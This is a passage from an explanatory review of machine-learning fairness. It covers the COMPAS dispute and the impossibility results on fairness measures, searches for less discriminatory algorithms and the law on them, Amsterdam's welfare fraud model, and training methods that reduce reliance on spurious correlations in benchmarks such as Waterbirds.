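The experiments with the Muon optimizer included no data about people. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) did include such data in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They trained image networks with four optimizers and measured the difference in performance between two groups in each dataset. The table gives this difference in percentage points of accuracy, or of AUC for the two skin cancer tasks, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. SGD is the standard form of gradient descent.

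| Task and groups | SGD | Adam | AdamW | Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy hair, by sex | 6.8 (0.3) | 7.9 (0.3) | 7.7 (0.1) | 7.3 (0.3) |
| Sex, by race | 3.3 (0.6) | 2.3 (0.6) | 2.7 (0.7) | 3.6 (0.2) |
| Ethnicity, by sex | 1.9 (0.3) | 0.9 (0.5) | 0.6 (0.1) | 1.5 (0.6) |
| Visible face, by sex | 4.3 (1.1) | 4.2 (0.9) | 6.8 (1.1) | 6.0 (0.3) |
| Skin cancer, by age | 4.1 (2.1) | 4.5 (1.7) | 3.4 (1.1) | 5.3 (3.2) |
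| Skin cancer, by skin type | 2.9 (1.1) | 2.3 (0.4) | 2.1 (0.9) | 3.5 (1.7) |

The researchers also tried six batch sizes (the number of examples the learner uses for each step) and four network depths. Across seven datasets and five measures of accuracy and fairness, the choice of optimizer mattered most in 23 of 35 comparisons. The optimizer had the largest effect on the gap between groups in five of the six datasets about people. For wavy hair, for example, the standard deviation of the gap was 0.43 points across optimizers, 0.18 across depths and 0.09 across batch sizes.

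This is fairly good evidence that the optimizer deserves attention, but no single optimizer is always the fairest. AdamW gave the smallest gap for ethnicity and the largest for visible faces. In the skin cancer tasks, most differences between optimizers were no larger than the variation between runs of the same optimizer.

### The data view's reply

One could argue that training choices mostly enlarge inequalities that the data created. Private training lowered accuracy on the 8s after Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had removed more than 90% of them, and when they left only 50, the model could not learn the digit at all. Hall and colleagues found no amplification when group and class were unrelated in the data. Blanzeisky and Cunningham largely corrected their models' underestimation of the disadvantaged group's success by adding artificial examples of successful applicants from that group. Tuning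 the learner's settings had barely helped in preliminary tests. However, they made some of the artificial examples by relabelling rejected applicants as admitted, so the result does not show what more real data would do.

The choices also rarely changed which group did worst. Women and older people had higher error rates than men and younger people both before and after pruning, and the speech system made the most errors on Black speakers at every depth. Tan and colleagues report the size of each gap but not which group did worse. The evidence that training choices change how unequal the errors are is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they change which group bears most of them.

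This reply explains a lot, but it doesn't show that the data are the only cause. When researchers keep the data fixed and change one training choice, any change in the gap beyond normal variation between runs must come from that choice. Having few training examples doesn't fully explain a group's errors either. In an experiment with wildlife photographs, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the network recognized reptiles well with or without private training, even though reptiles were fairly rare in the training data. Hooker adds that collecting balanced data requires developers to know which groups to balance and to label everyone's membership, which is often infeasible.

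It may be impossible to say how much of a gap comes from the data and how much from the learner, because changing either one can remove nearly all of it. In the calculation about stopping early, the gap after 50 steps almost disappears if developers train for 1,000 steps instead. It disappears completely if the groups are the same size, because both weights then have 8% of their error left after 50 steps.

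An experiment that varied both the data and the training choices could show how much their effects depend on each other. Researchers could take a large collection of faces or voices and draw training sets of equal size in which one group makes up 2%, 10% or 50% of the examples. They would then compare ordinary training with private training, pruning, early stopping and different optimizers on each set, using enough random seeds to measure the variation between runs. If the training choices stopped affecting the gap in error rates once the groups were equal in size, the view that these harms come from the data would be largely right. If pruning still raised one group's error rate more, the cause would have to be something other than the group's size, such as greater variety within it or poorer recordings. The researchers would also need to compare models with the same overall accuracy, because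 private and heavily compressed models usually make more errors, and any method that lowered accuracy as much might also widen the gap.

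## Can discriminatory decisions be removed without losing accuracy?

Some researchers treat fairness as a constraint on the learner. A constraint can only rule models out, so the most accurate model that satisfies it cannot beat the most accurate model overall, and may well be worse. Others reply that many different models are about equally accurate, so developers need only look for one that discriminates less. Both groups assume that people agree on what counts as discrimination. A 2016 dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending, showed that people may disagree about this.

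### Two ways to count the same errors

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score of 5 or more as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
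| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had a higher score, which is a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%. COMPAS also gave low scores to 48% of white reoffenders but 28% of Black ones. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

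Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with higher scores were about equally likely to reoffend. Among defendants with higher scores, 63% of the 2,174 Black defendants and 59% of the 854 white defendants reoffended. ProPublica accepted that the rate was about 60% for both groups.

ProPublica and Northpointe both did the arithmetic correctly, but they divided the same counts by different totals. ProPublica calculated what share of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged by COMPAS, while Northpointe calculated what share of the people flagged by COMPAS reoffended. Even by Northpointe's kind of measure, COMPAS treated women and men differently. Among people it rated high risk (8 or more), an estimated 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did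 not use it.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. Let p be a group's *base rate*, the share of its members who reoffend, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false positive rate, FPR, then depends on these two quantities and the false negative rate, FNR:

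FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

In a hypothetical example, a model predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 70% of those it flags do reoffend, and it misses 30% of reoffenders. Group A has a base rate of 50%, so the model catches 350 of its 500 reoffenders. Those 350 are 70% of everyone flagged, so the model also flags 150 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. Group B has a base rate of 30%. The model catches 210 of its 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 90 of the other 700 people, a false positive rate of about 13%. Raising B's rate to 30% to match A's would mean 210 wrong flags, and then only half of the people flagged in B would be reoffenders.

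Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions: scores should be calibrated within each group, reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to its number of reoffenders. If reoffenders average y and non-reoffenders average x, then

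(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

which gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). Two groups with different base rates can have the same x and the same y only if y is 1 and x is 0, and that requires perfect prediction. The result applies to human judges as much as to software.

In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. These figures deserve some caution because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important problem in the datasets that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. The datasets also record arrests and charges rather than crimes, so part of the difference in base rates may come from policing. The mathematics holds for whatever outcome the data record, but it cannot establish whether that outcome is the right one.

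A developer's intention to make a model "fair" is therefore incomplete until someone chooses a measure of fairness. That choice depends on how the model's decisions affect people. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) suggests that false positives matter most when a model's output leads to punishment, such as denial of bail, and that false negatives matter most when it leads to help.

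Better predictions reduce the conflict, so it does not show that fairness lowers accuracy. If 90% of flagged people reoffended and the model missed only 10% of reoffenders, the false positive rates in the example would be 10% and about 4%, a gap of 6 percentage points instead of 17.

### When equal treatment must cost accuracy

US discrimination law usually measures disparity by *selection rates*, the share of each group that gets a loan, a job or, in the example, a flag. A perfect model would flag 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so equal selection rates would force it to make mistakes. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated how accurate a model must be before this matters. They score a model's usefulness as

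U = TPR − λ × FPR

where TPR is the share of true positives that the model catches and λ is the relative cost of false positives.

With λ set to 1, the cheapest way to equalize the perfect model is to flag 200 more people in group B. All 200 are non-reoffenders, out of 1,200 in the two groups together, so U falls from 1 to 0.83. The imperfect model in the example catches 70% of reoffenders and wrongly flags 240 of the 1,200 others, so its U is only 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Some rule must therefore exist that flags both groups at the same rate and is at least as useful. The general threshold is

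U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (p₁ − p₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower base rates p₁ and p₂, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of true positives and negatives. Only models above U* face an unavoidable loss. On ProPublica's figures for Black and white defendants, the threshold is about 0.91, and COMPAS scores about 0.30.

Unequal base rates therefore do not always force a trade-off. But, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, developers may be unable to find the better rule, because it might depend on knowing in advance who will reoffend.

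### Four public programs

Rodolfa and colleagues tested whether making models fairer reduces their accuracy on real problems. A county in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail, San Jose in California wanted to find dangerous housing, and El Salvador's education ministry wanted to help 10,000 students likely to drop out. The researchers added a hypothetical program for 1,000 school fundraising appeals at risk of failing. For each problem, they measured *precision*, the share of selected cases that turned out to be at risk. They also compared groups by *recall*, the share of at-risk cases that the program selected.

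The most accurate models were far from fair. In Kansas, recall was about 50% higher for white people than for other people, and in El Salvador the disparity was as large as 250%. The researchers then gave each group its own cut-off score, chosen on past data to equalize recall, and tested the cut-offs on later data. Disparities shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programs.

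One likely reason is that the programs had few places. Suppose a program with 500 places moves 50 of them from one group to another. If 20 of the 50 people who lose a place are at risk, compared with 18 of the 50 who gain one, the program reaches two fewer people at risk and its precision falls by 0.4 percentage points. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where places are plentiful, or where the available data predict much less accurately for one group.

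This is good evidence that fairness can be achieved with little loss of accuracy, but weaker evidence that developers need only look for a fairer model. In Kansas, the researchers trained many types of model with many settings, and every one had a significant disparity until they changed the cut-offs. Separate cut-offs for each group may also be unlawful in some settings, because US law generally prohibits *disparate treatment*, which includes explicitly taking a protected characteristic such as race into account.

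### What retraining can find

Choosing among retrained models avoids that legal problem, because none of the models has to use race or sex. Laufer and colleagues tested this approach on a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained 10,000 versions of each model, varying either the random seed or the sample of training data. They repeatedly drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups on one set of people, and tested it on another set. The table shows the average change compared with a typical version.

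| Model | What varied | Change in gap | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 points | +0.012 |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 |

The random forest became both fairer and more useful, so fairness can improve without a loss of usefulness, though a gain of one point or less is small. Logistic regression became less useful. The decision tree did too, but its loss could have been due to chance. On a smaller German credit dataset, the search made no reliable difference.

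Searching for longer soon stops helping. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose that a company stop when

expected reduction in disparity from one more model ≤ c/b

where c is the cost of training a model and b is the value of reducing the disparity by one unit. If another model costs $100 and a one-point reduction is worth $10,000, the company should stop once it expects to gain less than 0.01 points. Their method calculates an upper limit on this gain from the models trained so far. On credit and housing data, the gain fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. A company could show such a calculation to a court, but it covers only the training procedure that the company chose to repeat. Another type of model, or better data, might still do much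 better.

### Less discriminatory algorithms in law

In the United States, a policy that looks neutral can be illegal if it has a *disparate impact* on a protected group. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan must first show that the lender approves fewer women than men. The lender can respond that its model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need equally well.

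In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that a less discriminatory model with the same accuracy almost always exists, because so many models perform equally well. Companies are also much better placed to find it than the people they turn down. Black and colleagues therefore want companies that defend a model in court to show that they made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model, and they want new regulations to require such searches. The experiments with retraining suggest that even if an alternative almost always exists, it may not help applicants much, because it may be only slightly less discriminatory.

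Courts would also have trouble recognizing a better model. Laufer and colleagues point out that a plaintiff who has the company's data can build a model that fits those data perfectly and shows no disparity in them, but is useless for new applicants. They propose asking whether one could reasonably expect the alternative to perform as well in future. They also found that the version with the smallest disparity in one test often did not have the smallest in the next, so a company that searched in good faith may have rejected a model that later proves fairer.

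US regulators have not settled how much a company must spend on a less discriminatory alternative. In 2020 the Department of Housing and Urban Development said that an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", and in 2023 it said that some extra cost would not rule one out. Several federal and state regulators told companies to search for alternatives. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Job applicants can still bring such claims themselves under the Civil Rights Act, which the order did not repeal.

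EU law prohibits *indirect discrimination*, in which a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A fairer model that performs equally well would be evidence that the original was unnecessary. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, including registration.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

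Amsterdam set out to build a fair model in 2019, while the Netherlands was dealing with a scandal in which the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or migrants' children. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city tried to avoid repeating the scandal.

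The model, called Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which welfare applications need investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It chose a type of model that shows how each feature affects the score, and gave it 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and obvious stand-ins for them such as postal codes.

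The training data were 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. A council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some features, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the project, which the council considered disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

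Leaving out nationality did not make the model neutral, as the figures for the original version show.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

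The last measure, which resembles Northpointe's, makes the model look biased against Dutch applicants, and the other three make it look biased against non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The figures imply that, by the city's labels, about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would meet the city's standard but still flag about 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

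The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training examples. Among cases worth investigating, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The retrained model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of both groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong had grown substantially. The gap in false positive rates between full-time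 parents and other applicants had also grown substantially, and the city had not checked the figures for parents.

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Applicants with children also fared worse than those without. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved one. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, however, the model appeared to do better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

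Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low for ordinary applicants, which the city could have raised. The reversal is harder to explain. The new weights may have overcorrected or the applicants may have changed, and chance may also have played a part. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance.

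Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Some of the team had wanted another year of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city was going back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. His objection is a good reason not to treat the old process as neutral, but it does not justify using a model that was not clearly fairer and may not have been more accurate.

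### Telling a real trade-off from a poor search

Amsterdam's pilot is weak evidence that fairness reduces accuracy, since the model may have been neither fair nor accurate. A trade-off is real when no model could do better with the information available. The employer who predicts aptitude from noisy résumés faces a real trade-off, because no single straight line can close the gap between the groups without raising the average error.

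An apparent trade-off between accuracy and avoiding discrimination may also be an artefact of the target used to measure accuracy. Obermeyer and colleagues trained a health model to predict chronic illness. It looks less accurate than the model trained to predict cost if both are judged on how well they predict cost, but it was better at finding sick people.

To find out whether a trade-off between accuracy and fairness comes from a poor search, developers could fix the target and the fairness measure in advance and then widen the search in stages, starting with retrained copies of one model and then adding other types of model, objectives that penalize disparity and, where the law allows, separate cut-offs for each group. At each stage they would record the smallest disparity found at each level of accuracy. If wider searches kept finding fairer models that were just as accurate, the original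 trade-off came from a poor search. If very different methods all reached the same limit, it would more likely lie in the data, and adding a more informative feature should move it. Developers would need to choose models using cases from one period and test them on cases from a later one, with enough people in each group to distinguish a real difference from chance.

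## Do special training methods remove reliance on spurious correlations?

If a learner's design leads a model to rely on a shortcut, changing the design should reduce that reliance. Since 2019 researchers have proposed many training methods to do this and tested most of them on the same few datasets. One of the most popular is Waterbirds, in which the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The table shows the number of training images of each kind.

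| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the images. A model that judged by the background alone would be 95% accurate on a held-out test with the same mix, but wrong about every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network in the ordinary way until it classified every training image correctly, its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

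### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss over all examples with the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max over groups g of (1/n_g) × [sum of ℓ(f(x), y) over the n_g examples in g]

The method, *group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), gives each group a weight and, at every training step, raises the weights of groups with high losses. Each example changes the model in proportion to its group's weight, so a group with a high loss gains influence over the model until its loss falls.

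Group DRO can fail if the network is large enough to memorize its training data. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the worst group's training loss is also close to zero, so there is little left for group DRO to reduce. On photographs of celebrities, where blond men are the rare group, group DRO with standard settings had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as ordinary training.

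The researchers therefore made memorization harder. With weight decay 10,000 times as strong as usual, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% with group DRO but only 21.3% with ordinary training, which traded accuracy on the rare group for accuracy on the others. After a wider search for good settings, the figures rose to 91.4% and 63.7%. The choice of training objective therefore matters only when the network cannot memorize the exceptions. Group DRO also requires someone to recognize the background as a shortcut and record it for every training image.

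### Comparing environments

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a method that does not need such records. It needs training data from several *environments*, such as different countries or hospitals, in which the shortcut is more reliable in some than in others. Cows might stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, while their shape stays the same. The method minimizes

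sum over environments e of R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × f) at w = 1)²

where R_e is the average loss in environment e and w is a number that multiplies the model's output. If the slope is not zero, the model would do better in that environment by being more confident or less confident. The penalty therefore favours models whose confidence is right in every environment at once.

The researchers tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as low or high. They deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape predicted the label correctly 75% of the time. Colour predicted it correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. A model that relied on shape should therefore be 75% confident in both environments, while one that relied on colour should be 80% confident in the first and 90% in the second, so no single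 confidence level would be right for both.

In the test environment, colour gave the right answer only 10% of the time. Ordinary training produced a network that was 17.1% accurate there, compared with 66.9% for the new method and 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. But colour was the better predictor in both training environments, so ordinary training had worked as it should. The failure is therefore more like the case of the surgical ink beside moles than that of the networks that ignored an equally good half of each image.

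Arjovsky and colleagues' proof that their method finds the stable features covers only linear models and can require many environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple case, with environments defined by two bits, in which the practical version of the method does worse than ordinary training.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's own errors to find the images that contradict the shortcut. They train a first model in the ordinary way but stop early, and collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set E. They then train a second model from the start to minimize

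λ × (sum of losses on examples in E) + (sum of losses on all other examples)

If the error set E contained exactly the 240 Waterbirds images with mismatched backgrounds, a λ of 19 would give them about as much total weight as the other 4,555 images. The actual E did not match those 240 images exactly. It included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of E but only 1.2% of the training data.

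A theorem by Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, helps explain why early mistakes are informative. Let β_s be the strength of the background as a signal, β_c the strength of the bird, and α the share of training images in which the two agree. In a simplified mathematical model of neural networks, early training tends to get the mismatched images wrong if

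β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

In Waterbirds, the background and the bird agree in 95% of images (α = 0.95), so the background needs to be only about 11% stronger than the bird to meet the condition. If they agreed in 60% of images, the background would have to be more than five times as strong. The condition requires both a correlation in the data and a learner biased toward the background.

Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.7%. The training used no records of the background, but Liu and colleagues used them to choose settings such as λ and the stopping point. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%, lower than with ordinary training. As few as 119 images with recorded backgrounds were enough to choose good settings, but somebody still has to notice that the background matters.

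### Controlling margins

Puli and colleagues changed the loss function to counteract the preference for maximum margins, which can favor a shortcut over a stable feature. Besides the squared penalty on the model's output, they tried a loss that equals log-loss up to a margin of u and treats any larger margin m as if it were 2u − m. If u is 2, a margin of 3 has the same loss as a margin of 1, so training pushes all margins towards 2. On Waterbirds, four losses of this type had worst-group accuracies between 75.9% and 80.5%, compared with 70.8% for log-loss. These figures are averages of only two runs.

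### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with a new one fitted on a small set of images in which all four groups are equally common, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. Retraining the last layer takes little computation, and it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%.

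The next table compares the methods on Waterbirds. It leaves out invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues published before Waterbirds existed.

| Method | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, special method | Use of group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | 63.7% | 91.4% | Training and choice of settings |
| Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues) | 72.6% | 86.7% | Choice of settings |
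| Margin control (Puli and colleagues) | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | Choice of settings |
| Last-layer retraining (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 74.9% | 92.9% | Retraining and choice of settings |

Group DRO, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining all lowered average accuracy, from 97–98% to about 94%. The averages are calculated for the same mix of images as in training, where the background is a helpful clue, so a model that stops using the background makes more mistakes. For the same reason, average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing settings.

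### What the network had already learned

Last-layer retraining can only reweight features that the network already has. Its success therefore suggests that ordinary training had produced good features for recognizing birds, but that the last layer gave too much weight to the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks on Waterbirds images and on the same birds against plain grey. A network trained on ordinary Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on images with backgrounds and 93.7% on grey. A network trained only on images whose background matched the type of bird had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% with backgrounds and 94% on grey, almost as good as the 95.5% of a network trained on grey images alone.

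These networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned useful features for birds before training on Waterbirds. But the researchers found similar results without pretraining, using images that joined a simple digit to a more complex picture. When the digit agreed with the label in 99% of training images, a network with a new last layer could classify the complex picture almost as accurately as a network trained only on the complex pictures. When the digit always agreed with the label and the complex picture was a car or a truck, accuracy was much lower. Networks can therefore fail to learn a stable feature, but a few exceptions to the shortcut may be enough to prevent this.

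A little extra training brought out an ability the Waterbirds network already had, so the network is arguably misaligned rather than merely incompetent, even in the strict sense OpenAI applied to Codex. The same might be true of an X-ray network that relied on the metal token. Developers could check by retraining its last layer.

The same explanation accounts for only part of the preference for texture over shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 on images without their original textures, the share of pictures with conflicting shape and texture that it classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images raised the share to 81.4%.

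### How well ordinary training can do

The table's figures for ordinary training range from 63.7% to 74.9%, although every team used a similar network on the same dataset. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, running each combination five times. Ordinary training then reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 85.6% for Just Train Twice and 87.1% for group DRO, so much of the special methods' apparent advantage had come from weak baselines.

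The best result, 89.1%, came from discarding training images until every group was as small as the smallest. This left four groups of 56 images, or 224 in total, less than 5% of the original data. LeCun's proposal to balance the categories works well here, as long as developers balance the combinations of bird and background. Balancing only the numbers of waterbirds and landbirds by discarding images gave 82.4%, less than ordinary training.

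Group DRO had a clear advantage on one of the four datasets, in which a model judges whether two sentences contradict each other. The model can use words such as "never" as a shortcut, because they are more common in contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 78.0% for group DRO and no more than 69.6% for any other method.

All the methods depended on group labels to choose settings. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. Knowing the shortcut therefore seems to matter more when developers compare models than when they train them.

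*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reached a similar conclusion about a broader problem, in which a model must handle a kind of image it has never seen. For example, a model might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then classify sketches. The paper compared ordinary training with eight special methods, including group DRO and invariant risk minimization, by training 45,900 networks across seven datasets. Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best of the special methods.

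Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that some earlier researchers had not explained how they chose their settings and so may have used the test data. They therefore consider a method incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings without that data. But their comparison is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because in six of the seven datasets the main change was in how the images looked. Only the coloured digits had a shortcut whose relation to the label reversed.

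### Doubts about the benchmarks

Waterbirds has one shortcut, which is easy to see, takes only two values and was known to the dataset's creators. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues point out that all four of the usual datasets also have groups of very unequal size. A method that does little more than balance the groups can therefore do well on all four, but this doesn't show that it would help with a subtler fault.

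Tan and colleagues warn that Waterbirds may be too simple to represent real fairness problems. They compared about a dozen methods, including group DRO and last-layer retraining, on Waterbirds and six datasets about people. Many did not reliably do better than well-tuned ordinary training. *Data augmentation* changes the data without requiring new photographs, for example by cropping or distorting the training images. A combination of these techniques narrowed the gaps between groups more consistently and did not reduce accuracy.

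### Newer methods and vision-language models

Some recent work keeps ordinary training and changes which examples the model sees. Fazla and Hashemi first train a network to rely on the shortcut by giving more weight to examples that are easy for it. They then train a second network to predict what the first cannot. They use the losses of the two networks to score separately how hard the background and the bird are in each image, and select examples by these scores. Ordinary training on the selected tenth of Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over ordinary training on the full dataset, and the selection required no group labels.

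Models that handle both images and text also rely on backgrounds. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. On Waterbirds, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 54.4% after ordinary training, 73.7% after group DRO and 79.6% after the paper's method.

That method is a form of *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove something a model has learned. In its most successful version, a language model suggests things that often appear with an object, and a detector finds them in images. The researchers then collect images to keep, which show the object without its usual surroundings, and images to unlearn, which show the surroundings without the object. The simplest version of their objective is

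−[average of log P(yes) on images to keep] + λ × [average of log P(yes) on images to unlearn]

where P(yes) is the probability that the model says the object is present. Minimizing this raises the probability when the object is there and lowers it when only the surroundings are. The best results came from a gentler version that also compares the new probabilities with the original model's.

Retraining raised the worst-group accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B from 46.3% to 62.8% on the researchers' own test of objects and surroundings. Another test used images that showed an object's usual surroundings without the object. The original model wrongly reported the object in 56–65% of cases, and the retrained models did so in 12–23%. These are large improvements, but the retrained model still answered incorrectly on more than a third of the worst group.

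It is also unclear how much of the improvement on Waterbirds came from unlearning. When the researchers fine-tuned CLIP without unlearning, on data they had derived from Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, only 2.5 points below their best result. Its average accuracy was lower, though, at 81.3% compared with 90.9%.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Developers most need help with shortcuts they have not noticed. In the closest test of this so far, Puli and colleagues used no group labels, even for choosing settings. Instead, they chose settings by the average of the model's accuracies on the two kinds of bird. Margin control had a worst-group accuracy of 74.5–78.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training and 71.7% for Just Train Twice. On the celebrity photographs, margin control had 70.3–76.7%, compared with 57.5% for ordinary training and 53.3% for Just Train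 Twice.

This is encouraging, but the researchers used well-known benchmarks whose shortcuts they already knew. The unlearning method goes further by using a language model to suggest possible shortcuts. The language model can probably suggest that boats often appear with water, but it seems less likely to suggest the image grain from a particular scanner.

Every method needs some assumption about what makes a feature spurious. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the network had to identify the background and the bird was the shortcut, and found similar results. The same images can therefore support either task.

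The theory behind margin control assumes that the stable feature predicts the label perfectly, which is false for the coloured digits. Just Train Twice assumes that the network learns the shortcut first, which may not hold for complex shortcuts such as the watermarks that Marty and colleagues added to digits. If the network learns the watermarks later, the first model, whose training is stopped early, might make mistakes on digits with unusual shapes, and giving those digits more weight would not necessarily reduce the final model's reliance on watermarks.

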